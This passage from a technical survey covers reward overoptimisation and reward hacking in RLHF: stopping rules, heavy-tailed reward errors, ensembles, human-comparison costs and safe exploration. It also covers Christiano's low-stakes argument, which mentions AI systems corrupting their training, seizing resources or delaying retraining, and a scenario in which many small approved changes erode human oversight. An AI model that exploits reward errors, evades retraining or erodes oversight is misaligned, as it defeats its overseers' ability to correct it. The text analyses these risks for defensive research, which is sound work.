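*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why the true reward first rises and then falls. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. The policy's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function rises fastest in one fixed direction. The possible sets of frequencies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. On each face, the policy never takes some action in some situation, and that frequency cannot fall below zero.

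If the directions of the learned and true rewards are less than 90 degrees apart, moving from a point inside the polytope in the learned reward's steepest direction also raises the true reward. When the path reaches a face, it must turn to follow the face. The new direction still raises the learned reward, but it may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction and so lower the true reward.

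For example, suppose the two directions are 60 degrees apart and each reward rises by 1 for each unit travelled in its own direction. While the path follows the learned reward's direction, each unit adds 1 to the learned reward and 0.5 to the true reward. If the path then meets a face that turns it another 60 degrees away from the true direction, each further unit still adds 0.5 to the learned reward but takes 0.5 off the true one, even though the angle between the two rewards' directions is still 60 degrees.

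This leads to a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the two rewards. A move at an angle φ to the learned reward could be at an angle of φ + θ to the true one, so it is certain to do no harm only if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. That is the same as requiring cos φ ≥ sin θ. Engineers should therefore stop before the first move for which

gain in learned reward / distance moved < sin θ × (greatest possible gain per unit of distance).

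Distance here means the change in the frequencies. If θ is 10 degrees, optimisation can continue until the policy's rate of gain falls below 17% of the maximum. The threshold is 50% at 30 degrees and 87% at 60 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues proved that stopping there gives the best worst-case result on the path if the rate of gain falls steadily along it, as it does in steepest ascent.

They tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as finding a way across a grid, where they could vary both rewards. Overoptimisation, where the true reward rose and then fell, occurred in 19.3% of the experiments, but never with the stopping rule. Stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem, because the rule stops as soon as *any* reward within the angle could fall, even though the true reward might still be rising. The losses were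 smaller when the angle was small.

The researchers had constructed both rewards, so they could calculate θ. Engineers who have only a learned reward need another way to bound it, and if their bound is too small, the rule may not prevent any of the damage. An estimate of θ based on data from a narrow region can be far too low. In the running example, if each setting is a possible choice, all settings have equal weight, and each reward has its average subtracted, the angle between r̂ and J is about 4 degrees for settings between 0 and 1, where people have answered questions. It is about 142 degrees for settings between 0 and 10. The bound has to hold for everything the policy can do, so estimating it requires answers about distant options.

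A related approach treats θ as uncertain and optimises for the worst case. Karwowski and colleagues derive an objective for maximising the lowest true reward consistent with the angle. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) similarly trains policies against a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. These methods can change the direction of optimisation as well as stop it, but they still depend on how large a set of rewards the engineers consider plausible.

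### When a small KL divergence is no protection

A small KL divergence may no longer mean a small risk if r̂ occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if, under the original policy, the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors grow. They prove that in this case some policies have an arbitrarily high average r̂ and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy, but are no better in J.

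One can construct such a policy by choosing a very high error t and giving outputs with errors above t a total probability of 10/t. This raises the average error by about 10 or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires if the original probability of an error above t was 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, or e^(−t), which is *light-tailed*.

| Error threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL if heavy-tailed | KL if light-tailed |
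|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.6 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the reward errors have a light tail, huge errors are so improbable under the starting policy that making them even slightly more common requires a large KL divergence, whereas with a heavy tail the required divergence falls towards zero. The last policy is well within TRPO's limit of 0.01 for a single step, yet its learned reward has risen by at least 10. If the errors are unrelated to J, the outputs that produce this increase are no better than average.

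This proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. The program would first have to sample an output with an enormous error, and in the last row these outputs originally had a probability of one in a trillion. A cap on r̂ would remove the infinite rewards but also hide real differences between outputs above the cap.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with both models, and 16,000 replies from a chat model with one of them. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring text. The best example they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results make the extreme failure unlikely for those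 two models, but a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

Optimisation can also be unsafe when the error has light tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that, if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This result requires independence, which they expect real errors to violate. In the running example, the error never exceeds 20, so it has no heavy tail. Optimising r̂ still leads to the worst setting because the error is largest where J is lowest.

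### Ensembles as a warning signal

Several reward models that fit the same answers may disagree about distant options, and engineers can treat the disagreement as a warning. Suppose they have three models for the running example:

| Model | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x − 0.025x² | 0.975 | 7.5 |
| x − 0.05x² | 0.95 | 5 |
| x − 0.15x² | 0.85 | −5 |

The models' predictions for a choice between x = 0 and x = 1 differ by less than three percentage points, so ordinary answers would hardly distinguish the models. At x = 10 the models clearly disagree. If the engineers maximise the average of the three models, they reach x = 6.7, where J is −4.4. If they maximise the lowest of the three, they reach x = 3.3, which is past the optimum but better than the starting point, with J at 0.56.

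In theory averaging can help too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, if r̂ is close enough to the true reward on the original policy's outputs, the gain from optimising it carries over to the true reward, and uses this to calculate how quickly averaging several models reduces the problem. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. If each model's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of m models has variance

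v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 50%. The disagreement between models depends on v(1 − ρ), so it disappears when they all make the same mistake.

Reward models are likely to share mistakes because they often have similar designs and learn from the same answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which ensembles often reduced overoptimisation, especially when their members already differed before learning from preferences. Members with related data and designs still shared errors, which the optimiser could exploit. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, both averaging and taking the minimum worked better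 and came close to pooling all the answers.

Even quite different models can fail together. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using as the reward the average judgement of four models from different developers, including the model being trained. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell.

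The standard deviation in Bayesian optimisation has the same weakness, because it measures how much functions that all come from one prior differ. If all three models in the table had the curvature of r̂, their predictions would agree at x = 10 and the error would go undetected. Only new answers about distant settings would then reveal it, and only if the people answering didn't make the same error.

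## How many human answers each method needs

Engineers can keep r̂ accurate as a design changes by asking people new questions, but the number of answers needed depends heavily on the questions. Nearly everyone can tell a good option from a terrible one, but people split almost evenly between two options of almost equal value. A small step produces such a pair, so checking every small step with people takes a very large number of answers.

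### The cost of testing every step

Suppose a step raises J by a small amount Δ, and the engineers ask people to compare the designs before and after it. The logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so under the Bradley–Terry model the share of people who prefer the new design is about

1/2 + Δ/4.

For a gain of 0.1, that is 52.5%. With T answers, the observed share varies around the true one with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√T). To be 95% confident that the step helped, on a one-sided test, the engineers need a share that exceeds one half by 1.645 standard deviations. Setting Δ/4 equal to 1.645/(2√T) gives

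T ≈ 10.8/Δ².

A gain of 0.1 requires about 1,080 answers, and a gain of 0.05 requires about 4,320. Even with that many, the observed share falls below the threshold by chance about half the time. Detecting a real gain 95% of the time requires four times as many answers.

A step half as long gains about half as much, so testing it takes four times as many answers, and there are twice as many steps to test. Covering the same distance therefore costs about eight times as much. Near a maximum the cost rises faster still, because J is almost flat there. These are the totals for the running example, with every step tested separately:

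| Step length | Answers to get from x = 0 to x = 1 | Answers to get from x = 1 to x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 170 | 3,100 |
| 0.25 | 1,400 | 52,000 |

The last step, from 1.75 to 2, uses most of the 52,000 answers but raises J by only 0.016, so it is not worth taking.

People may be even worse at noticing small differences than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) lets people's ability to notice a small gain depend on a power p of the gain. For an objective with a single, well-curved peak, the number of comparisons its method needs to get within ε of the top grows like 1/ε^(2p). Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many comparisons under Bradley–Terry, where p = 1, and would take 64 times as many if p were 3.

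Far fewer answers would be enough if people made mistakes at a fixed rate. If a judge were right 80% of the time however close the options were, the majority of seven independent answers would be right 97% of the time, whether the gain was 0.1 or 0.001.

### Sharing answers between steps

Testing each step separately ignores what earlier answers revealed about J, whereas a learned reward fits one function to all the answers. Suppose J rises by 0.1 at each of ten equal steps. Separate tests would take about 10,800 answers. If the engineers assume that the slope is constant, every answer helps to estimate the same number, and about 1,080 answers are enough for all ten steps. But the assumption has to be right. In the running example the slope falls steadily, so assuming a constant slope would take the design past x = 2.

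More flexible models need more answers. For a model with d parameters and T answers, *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the parameter error proportional to √(d/T). Under this bound, a model with twice as many parameters needs about twice as many answers to reach the same error, and reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many. The bound holds only if some parameter values reproduce the true reward exactly and the questions provide information about every combination of parameters. In the running example, comparisons between settings from 0 to 1 barely meet the second condition because they depend so little on the curvature.

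A learned reward has another advantage when the design is a language model. The goal is then an average over many prompts, but people usually compare two replies to a single prompt. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) treats the choice of prompt and the judge's mistakes as separate sources of randomness. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer reduces the effect of mistakes but gives no information about the other prompts.

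Counting wins over many prompts can also mislead. A new policy that is better by 0.5 on 90% of prompts and worse by 10 on the rest would win 56% of comparisons, even though its average J is 0.55 lower. An accurate r̂ would reveal the drop because it estimates how large each difference is.

Bayesian optimisation also uses each human answer to inform several estimates, because its kernel correlates the reward at different points. The information-gain bound on its regret describes how much this helps. Newton-type methods benefit most from using each answer for several estimates, because a quadratic model of 100 variables has thousands of coefficients, too many to test separately.

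### Asking about options further apart

The engineers also need fewer answers if they make the probe distance longer than the step. Suppose the design is at x = 1 and they are deciding whether to move to 1.1. If they compare 0.95 with 1.05, the difference in J is 0.05 and they need about 4,320 answers. Comparing 0.5 with 1.5 takes fewer than 50, and comparing 0 with 2 takes roughly a dozen. Because J is a parabola, dividing the difference in J by the distance gives the correct slope of 0.5 at x = 1 for all three pairs. The engineers can therefore compare 0 with 2 and still move only to 1.1.

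Longer probes reduce the number of answers needed even more when the goal is to measure curvature. At x = 2, about 400 comparisons of 1.5 with 2.5 give the slope with a standard error of 0.1. Measuring the curvature with the same standard error takes about 26,000 answers, split between comparing 2 with 1.5 and comparing 2 with 2.5. If the outer settings are 0 and 4 instead, about 130 answers are enough. A Newton step based on human answers is therefore practical only with long probes, and it relies on the curvature staying constant between the outer settings.

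Very long probes waste answers, because near-unanimous choices reveal little about the size of a gap. Chayti and colleagues have a simple way to estimate that size, which shows how quickly the cost rises. They repeat a question until the answer changes. If k identical answers come first, the estimate is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k,

in favour of the option that won those k comparisons. The estimate is correct on average. It takes 3 answers on average if the options are equal and about 10 if 90% of people agree. For x = 2 and x = 10, it would take about 9 million. The procedure makes the best use of answers when the largest gap is about 1.5, where 82% of people prefer the better option.

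Probing further away is also risky if J has an unexpected shape. Suppose the engineers assume that J is a parabola with a known curvature and want to find out whether its peak is at 1.9 or 2.1. Comparing 1.9 with 2.1 would take about 108,000 answers, because their values differ by only 0.01. Comparing 0 with 4 would take about 270, because their values differ by 0.2. But if J peaked at 2 and then fell more steeply than a parabola, so that J(4) was −1 instead of 0, the same calculation would put the peak at 1.5, and more answers comparing 0 with 4 would make the engineers more confident in that wrong location.

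### More variables

Jamieson and colleagues proved a limit on what any method can achieve with noisy answers. They considered objectives with a single, well-curved peak. With d variables and T answers, even the best method ends up, in the worst case, below the maximum by an average amount of at least the order of

√(d/T).

Halving this error takes four times as many answers. This limit applies both to noisy scores and to comparisons that become unreliable near ties. If people could report noisy gradients, the error would shrink in proportion to 1/T, and halving it would take only twice as many answers.

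Their own method picks one variable at random and searches along it, repeatedly narrowing the interval that contains the best value. It repeats each question until the answer is clear. The engineers do not know the gap Δ beforehand, so the stopping rule has to work for any gap. This raises the guaranteed maximum from 1,080 answers to about 15,500 for a gain of 0.1 at 95% confidence.

The method avoids near-ties by considering three equally spaced settings, because a well-curved function cannot be equally high at all three. In the running example, people split evenly between 1.5 and 2.5, but the function's values at 1.5 and 3.5 differ by 0.5. The error is then at most of the order of d√(d/T), ignoring logarithms. This left a gap of a factor of d between the upper and lower bounds that Jamieson and colleagues proved.

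Later work has closed most of the gap. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shamir, 2012) shows that with d variables and T noisy scores, the best achievable error is of order d/√T. Reaching the same error with ten times as many variables therefore takes a hundred times as many scores. *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) gives a gradient-type method that uses only comparisons and whose error shrinks with T at the best possible rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Its guarantee can still be worse than Shamir's limit by a factor of about √d, depending on the shape of the permitted region.

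Chayti and colleagues have since proved directly that the number of comparisons must grow with d² when there are many variables and judgements are noisy. Their proof uses a limit on how much information each answer can give about where the optimum is. If the answers together give an amount of information I, that leaves I/d for each of the d variables. The squared error is then at least about d/I in each variable, and at least about d²/I in total. Keeping the total error constant as d grows therefore takes information proportional to d², and because each answer gives only a limited amount, the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast.

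Noise matters more here than the limit of one bit per comparison. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) studies a judge who never makes mistakes. Over a wide range of accuracies, the paper's method needs about as many comparisons as the best method needs exact scores, apart from logarithmic factors, so an engineer with a perfect judge gains little by asking for scores instead.

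Shamir also found an exception for quadratic objectives, where the error can fall much faster, like d²/T. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 with ten variables would take about 10,000 scores instead of 1,000,000. The algorithm keeps measuring J at a fixed distance from the current point, even as its steps shrink. Distant measurements locate the peak better because two parabolas with slightly different peaks have almost the same values near those peaks but differ much more further away. Jamieson and colleagues also derived their lower limit from quadratics, but in their example the permitted region shrinks as T grows, which rules out distant probes.

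Shamir showed that the exception does not extend to all smooth objectives by constructing functions whose peaks differ but whose values are nearly the same everywhere else, so distant probes cannot be used to distinguish them. Even for quadratics, the faster rate applies only to the quality of the final recommendation. If every option shown also counts as a trial, the average regret per trial is still of order d/√T, because the distant probes are poor options.

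Asking several questions at once saves time but doesn't reduce the number of answers needed. *Faster Convergence with Multiway Preferences* (2023) shows that comparing m pairs in parallel can cut the number of rounds by a factor of up to m, until m reaches the number of variables. Asking one person to pick the best of m options cuts the number of rounds by a factor of only about log m. That may still be worthwhile if choosing among eight options takes a person little longer than choosing between two.

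### Choosing which replies people compare

A reward model usually starts from a language model that already represents many differences between replies, so people's answers have much less to determine. If they had to determine billions of parameters separately, and the number of answers needed grew with d², people could not give enough answers to train a language model. Engineers can reduce the number needed further by choosing which replies to show people.

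Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested how much this choice matters. For each prompt, the language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 replies and a program selected two of them for comparison. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the judge. The program updated its own small reward model after every 32 answers, while the language model stayed the same throughout. The researchers compared four selection rules:

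- *Passive* selection takes two replies at random.
- *Boltzmann exploration* favours replies with a high r̂ and ignores uncertainty.
- *Infomax* uses an ensemble of ten reward models and picks the pair whose outcome they disagree about most.
- *Double Thompson sampling* draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes its favourite reply, then keeps drawing until it finds a different favourite to compare it with.

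To score a rule, the researchers used its reward model to pick the best of 100 replies to each new prompt, then calculated how often the simulated judge would prefer that reply to an ordinary one. Double Thompson sampling worked best, needing only about 3,000 answers to match what passive selection achieved with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule they found that used no uncertainty estimates, but it performed much worse than double Thompson sampling.

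Infomax did very well at first and then fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept requesting human answers about replies whether or not those answers would help find the best reply. The models in an ensemble can disagree about exactly how bad a reply is long after they all rate it as bad.

The simulated judge gave the same answer twice to only about 62% of questions, which corresponds roughly to a 74–26 split. The researchers interpret this mainly as disagreement between people, since one person asked the same question again will rarely change their mind. The calculation of 1,080 answers for a gain of 0.1 similarly assumes that the answers are independent, so asking one person a thousand times would not be enough.

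The experiment shows that choosing questions well can improve r̂, but because the language model never changed, it doesn't show what happens when a policy keeps optimising r̂. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also used Thompson sampling with an uncertainty-aware reward model, but updated the language model as the answers came in.

### Google DeepMind's test of online exploration

A larger test followed from a Google DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used about 200,000 different training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science. They compared four algorithms:

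- *Offline RLHF* collects all the answers about replies from the starting model, fits r̂ and then trains the policy.
- *Periodic RLHF* collects answers in blocks of 25,600. After each block, it refits r̂ to all the answers so far and retrains the policy from the starting model. The next block of questions uses replies from the new policy.
- *Online RLHF* makes a small change to both r̂ and the policy after every 64 answers.
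- *Information-directed exploration* does the same but uses uncertainty to choose the questions.

In information-directed exploration, the current policy generates 16 replies to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs. Each of 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicts the outcome of every pair. The program then selects the pair whose predicted probability has the highest variance across the networks and requests an answer for it. These networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

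One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was two ways of saying "positive", and the pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "neutral". An answer about the second pair would provide much more information.

The policy then takes a small gradient step. For a reply y and a rival, let p be the probability, according to r̂, that people prefer y. The change to the policy is proportional to

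(p − 1/2 + ε) × gradient of log π(y) − β × gradient of the KL divergence between an anchor and π.

If r̂ gives y an 80% chance of winning, then p − 1/2 is +0.3 for y and −0.3 for its rival, so y becomes more likely and the rival less likely. The *anchor* is a moving average of the policy's earlier parameters, weighted towards the most recent, and β sets how strongly the KL term holds the policy near the anchor. Because the anchor moves with the policy, protection against slow drift has to come from the new answers.

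The online algorithm trains the policy on more pairs than people judge. It also uses r̂ to compare the best and worst of the 16 replies, and it repeats this kind of update on 64 more prompts without asking people about them. People judge the pairs whose ranking by r̂ is uncertain, while the policy learns mostly from pairs that r̂ ranks far apart.

With fewer than 20,000 answers, information-directed exploration matched what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. Sharing answers through r̂ is essential to this result. Twenty thousand answers are enough for about 310 rounds of updates, but they would have covered only about 18 rounds if the engineers had tested each one separately for a gain of 0.1. Versions that updated the policy directly from the answers, without a reward model, did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the online algorithm with a reward model.

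### Collapse during online training

Without the small positive number ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, online training improved for a while and then its performance collapsed, even with small steps and frequent new answers. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, and the policy ended up worse than with the nudge. Going back to a version saved before the collapse also gave a worse result. With the nudge, training kept improving without a lower learning rate.

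This may be because updates without the nudge can make both replies in a pair less likely, as in standard preference training. The nudge pushes slightly in favour of every reply the policy learns from, including the losers. Whatever the cause, the result weakens the argument that engineers can rely on short steps and fresh answers alone, since the update rule can still make the policy fail.

### How far the tenfold saving might carry over

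The experiment combines ideas from two of the three approaches. It updates the policy by local gradient steps and, as in Bayesian optimisation, uses a model of uncertainty to choose the questions. But it does not use that uncertainty to choose where the policy goes next. The questions stay close to the current policy because all 16 replies come from it, so the method cannot search for a distant peak as Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process would. It also does not use the curvature of the reward.

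Choosing by variance is essentially the infomax rule that did poorly in the long run in 2024. It may work better here because the policy improves during training, so most of its 16 replies are reasonable and fewer questions are wasted on bad ones. The 2026 comparison did not include double Thompson sampling, so it doesn't show which rule works better when the policy is changing.

The tenfold saving compares a complete online system with offline training, so it does not measure the value of choosing questions alone. Online RLHF with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training. Periodic RLHF is a weak baseline at this scale because it first updates its policy after 25,600 answers, and by then information-directed exploration has matched the full offline run. The 2024 experiment better isolates the effect of choosing questions because it tested every selection rule on the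 same fixed language model.

All the results also depend on a simulated judge, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Its answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The same judge measured the final performance, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's errors would score higher. The researchers tested only one language model and developed the algorithms by trial and error. They do not give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

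Asghari and colleagues also project that a million answers with their method would match a billion offline, a thousandfold saving. They get this figure by fitting the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (T/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, with separate values of a and b, and extending both curves. The offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times as many answers as anyone collected in the experiment. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison against the starting model. If either of them levelled off earlier, as every method did in the 2024 experiment, the projection would be wrong. The tenfold saving is a measurement, at least in simulation, while the thousandfold one is speculative.

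Earlier studies of active exploration, most of them from 2024 to 2026, found smaller savings. According to Asghari and colleagues, they reduced the number of human answers by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts. Some of the methods choose comparisons for training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Others reward the policy for producing replies whose value is uncertain, or treat disagreement among the language model's own replies as a sign of uncertainty. The studies use different baselines, so a factor of five in one is not necessarily worse than a factor of ten in another. Together they make it plausible that choosing questions well greatly reduces the number of answers needed, but not that a reduction of ten times or more is typical.

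The savings may be even smaller with real people. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the most informative questions can be hard to answer, such as a choice between very bad behaviour and irrelevant behaviour. A simulated judge answers these as readily as any other question, while a person may hesitate, guess or apply a different standard each time. Some selection rules partly avoid this problem, such as those based on information gain, which tend to favour questions the person can answer with confidence. Programs that choose questions during a live session also have to choose quickly, because people will not wait long for the next one.

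## When a single trial can do harm

Counting answers gives every question equal weight. That is reasonable when people judge a sketch, a simulation or a draft reply that nobody will use. But sometimes engineers have to put an option into effect before anyone can judge it. In the running example, finding out that x = 10 is terrible takes one answer either way, but if the design has to run at that setting first, running it also loses 15 units of J.

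Many systems fall somewhere in between. A search engine compares two rankings by showing them to someone who is looking for something, and a person testing an exoskeleton has to walk in it. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that users who repeatedly see two poor options have little reason to keep trusting the system, even when their answers are informative.

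This changes the advice on probe distance. Suppose the design is at x = 2, each question requires putting two settings into effect, and the engineers want to measure the slope with a standard error of 0.1.

| Settings compared | Answers needed | Average loss per answer | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2.5 | 400 | 0.0625 | 25 |
| 1 and 3 | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 0 and 4 | 25 | 1 | 25 |

Longer probes reduce the number of human answers needed, but here the total loss stays the same. Engineers may as well use the longest probes if only the total matters, but they need to keep probes short and collect more answers if one bad trial can do serious damage.

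### The low-stakes case

In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), proposed studying the less dangerous case separately. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

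His goal for such situations is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that acts as people want, to the order of

ρk√T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can lose, k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions.

In this argument, the value of a decision is the total reward people could expect if the system made that decision and then acted as they want from then on. The total loss is the sum, over all decisions, of the difference in value between the best choice and the one the system made. The lasting consequences of a mistake therefore count in full against the decision that caused them.

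The theory of online learning limits this sum. Suppose the system takes a gradient step after every decision, with learning rate η, and the losses are convex (shaped like a bowl, with no false minimum). The total loss is then at most

D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

where D is the distance from the starting point to the best fixed setting and G is the steepest slope of the loss. The first term is the cost of starting in the wrong place, which is high if the steps are short. The second is the cost of overreacting to individual decisions, which is high if the steps are long. The best compromise is η = D/(G√T), which gives a total of DG√T. DG is roughly the most that one decision can lose, so this is about ρ√T, and Christiano multiplies it by k to allow for the delay.

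Suppose there are 10,000 decisions, the delay is 10 decisions and the total value at stake is 100.

| Most one decision can lose (ρ) | Limit without retraining (ρT) | Limit with retraining (ρk√T) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |

With ρ = 0.001, retraining limits the loss to about 1% of the total value. With ρ = 0.1, the limit is the total value, so it offers no assurance. These figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude because the formula leaves out constants.

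The factor k is probably too pessimistic for convex losses. Engineers could train ten copies of the system and have each make every tenth decision, so that each copy received feedback on one decision before making its next. The total loss would then be of the order of ρ√(kT), or about 32 in the last row, which is still almost a third of the total at stake.

The low-stakes argument supports small gradient steps with frequent retraining, because nobody has to predict which decisions will turn out badly. If conditions change, the system may do poorly for a while and then adapt. Engineers can also reduce ρ by testing on a small scale. Moving one user in a thousand from x = 2 to x = 10 lowers the average J by only 0.016. Small-scale testing does not help, however, if the harm spreads to other users.

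### What the bound takes for granted

Christiano acknowledges that neural networks do not have convex losses. He argues that weak optimisation would also hold back a system with the right goals, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He calls this argument heuristic. Asghari and colleagues saw online training collapse despite small steps and fresh answers, which is a reason for caution.

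The proof also requires a correct objective. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate the true value of each decision, partly because some consequences take years to appear. If errors in r̂ make the system lose an extra 0.0005 on every decision, the extra loss over 10,000 decisions is 5, which is five times the limit in the first row of the table. More retraining on the same r̂ doesn't reduce this loss. Christiano chose the low-stakes case partly to isolate this problem. He claims that retraining would be roughly sufficient if the objective were good, which is much weaker than claiming that low-stakes systems are safe.

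Irreversible decisions can have a large ρ even when they look minor. Moving the design from x = 2 to x = 3 loses 0.25 per use. If the engineers reverse the move after 10 uses, the total loss is 2.5, but if they can't reverse it for 10,000 uses, the loss is 2,500. Keeping earlier versions working therefore reduces the possible loss.

Finally, retraining has to happen on time. Christiano's definition excludes AI systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If a system could put off retraining until all 10,000 decisions had been made, k would be 10,000 and the bound would be useless. A business that depends on the current version can also delay retraining for a long time.

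### Approving every step

Christiano warns that a situation can be very risky even if every individual decision is low-stakes. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of small ones. If people there did not understand what AI systems were doing, the systems could still cause enormous trouble through many small changes.

If people judged every change correctly, they could prevent this by approving or rejecting each one, because the overall change in J is the sum of the changes at each step. But judgements are noisy, so any practical rule has to tolerate small apparent losses.

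Suppose the design is at x = 2 and a program keeps proposing steps of 0.1 in the direction that raises r̂. People veto a step if fewer than 45% prefer the new setting to the current one. The first step lowers J by 0.0025, which moves the vote less than a tenth of a percentage point from an even split. Later steps also pass, each with at least 45% support, until the design reaches x = 6, where J is −3. Fewer than 2% of people would choose x = 6 over x = 2.

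Shorter steps make the problem worse. With steps of 0.05, support never falls below 45%, and the design reaches x = 10. If the rule allows a loss of e per step, the total loss over n steps can reach n × e, and halving the step length doubles n.

The remedy is to compare each proposal with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version. If at least 45% of people must prefer the new setting to x = 2, the design stops before x = 2.9, where J is still about 0.8. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) similarly requires the expected reward at every stage to stay within a fixed amount of a known baseline.

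Comparing versions with a fixed reference cannot reveal effects that people leave out of the comparison. Suppose each of 1,000 changes saves people a little time and reduces their ability to check the system by 0.1%. They might approve every change because the time saved is obvious and the reduced ability is not. By the end they would have only 37% of that ability left. Comparing the first and last versions would reveal the loss only if someone thought to ask about it, and by then it might be too late to go back.

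### SafeOpt

If one decision can cause a serious loss, a good average is not enough, and engineers need to avoid bad trials altogether. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimisation that tries only settings it can certify as safe. The engineers provide a threshold h that J must not fall below, at least one setting that they know is safe, and a limit L on how much J can change per unit of distance. Each round has four steps:

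1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements and calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound on J at each setting.
2. Add a new setting to the safe set if, for some setting already in the set, its lower bound minus L times the distance to the new setting is at least h.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could be the best and those that could allow the set to grow.
4. Try whichever of these settings has the widest confidence interval.

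Looking for settings that could enlarge the safe set matters because a simpler version that chose settings only for their high upper bounds sometimes skipped mediocre ones at the edge of the set and got stuck at a local optimum.

In the running example, suppose the threshold is −1 and L is 4, the steepest slope of J between 0 and 10. Because J(0) = 0, the first trial can be at most (0 + 1)/4 = 0.25 from the start. If the engineers measure J exactly and always try the furthest permitted setting, they try 0.25, 0.56, 0.93, 1.36 and 1.83, after which x = 2 is in the safe set. They can never go beyond x = 4.83, where J reaches −1, so x = 10 is never tried. If each measurement could be wrong by 0.2, they would still need only five trials before reaching x = 2. But measuring J that precisely from comparisons would take about 2,000 answers, as many as the five trust-region trials take.

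L limits the slope, whereas the guarantee for gradient steps used a limit on curvature. If the engineers knew that the slope at the start was 1 and the curvature at most 0.5, they could certify everything up to x = 4.83 without running a trial. They would also reject the Newton step to x = 10. The engineers can add a safety check like this to any of the three methods if they know the limit it depends on.

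Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. The proof assumes that trying one setting does not change the consequences of trying another, so it does not cover irreversible steps. In tests on recorded data, including film ratings and the responses of rats with spinal injuries to electrical stimulation, SafeOpt rarely made an unsafe choice, while the ordinary upper confidence bound rule soon did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) builds on the algorithm to tune flying robots, running every trial on a real machine.

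### When the safety guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the smoothness limit L being correct. If the engineers took L from r̂, they would get 1 instead of 4, and the rule of trying the furthest permitted setting would eventually take them to x = 4.91, where J is −1.11. This violation is small, but a sudden change is more dangerous. In the earlier example of a part that breaks above x = 1.2, even L = 4 permits the trial at 1.36, where J would be −2.1. Setting L much too high avoids some of these errors but slows the search, since with L = 40 the first step could be at most 0.025.

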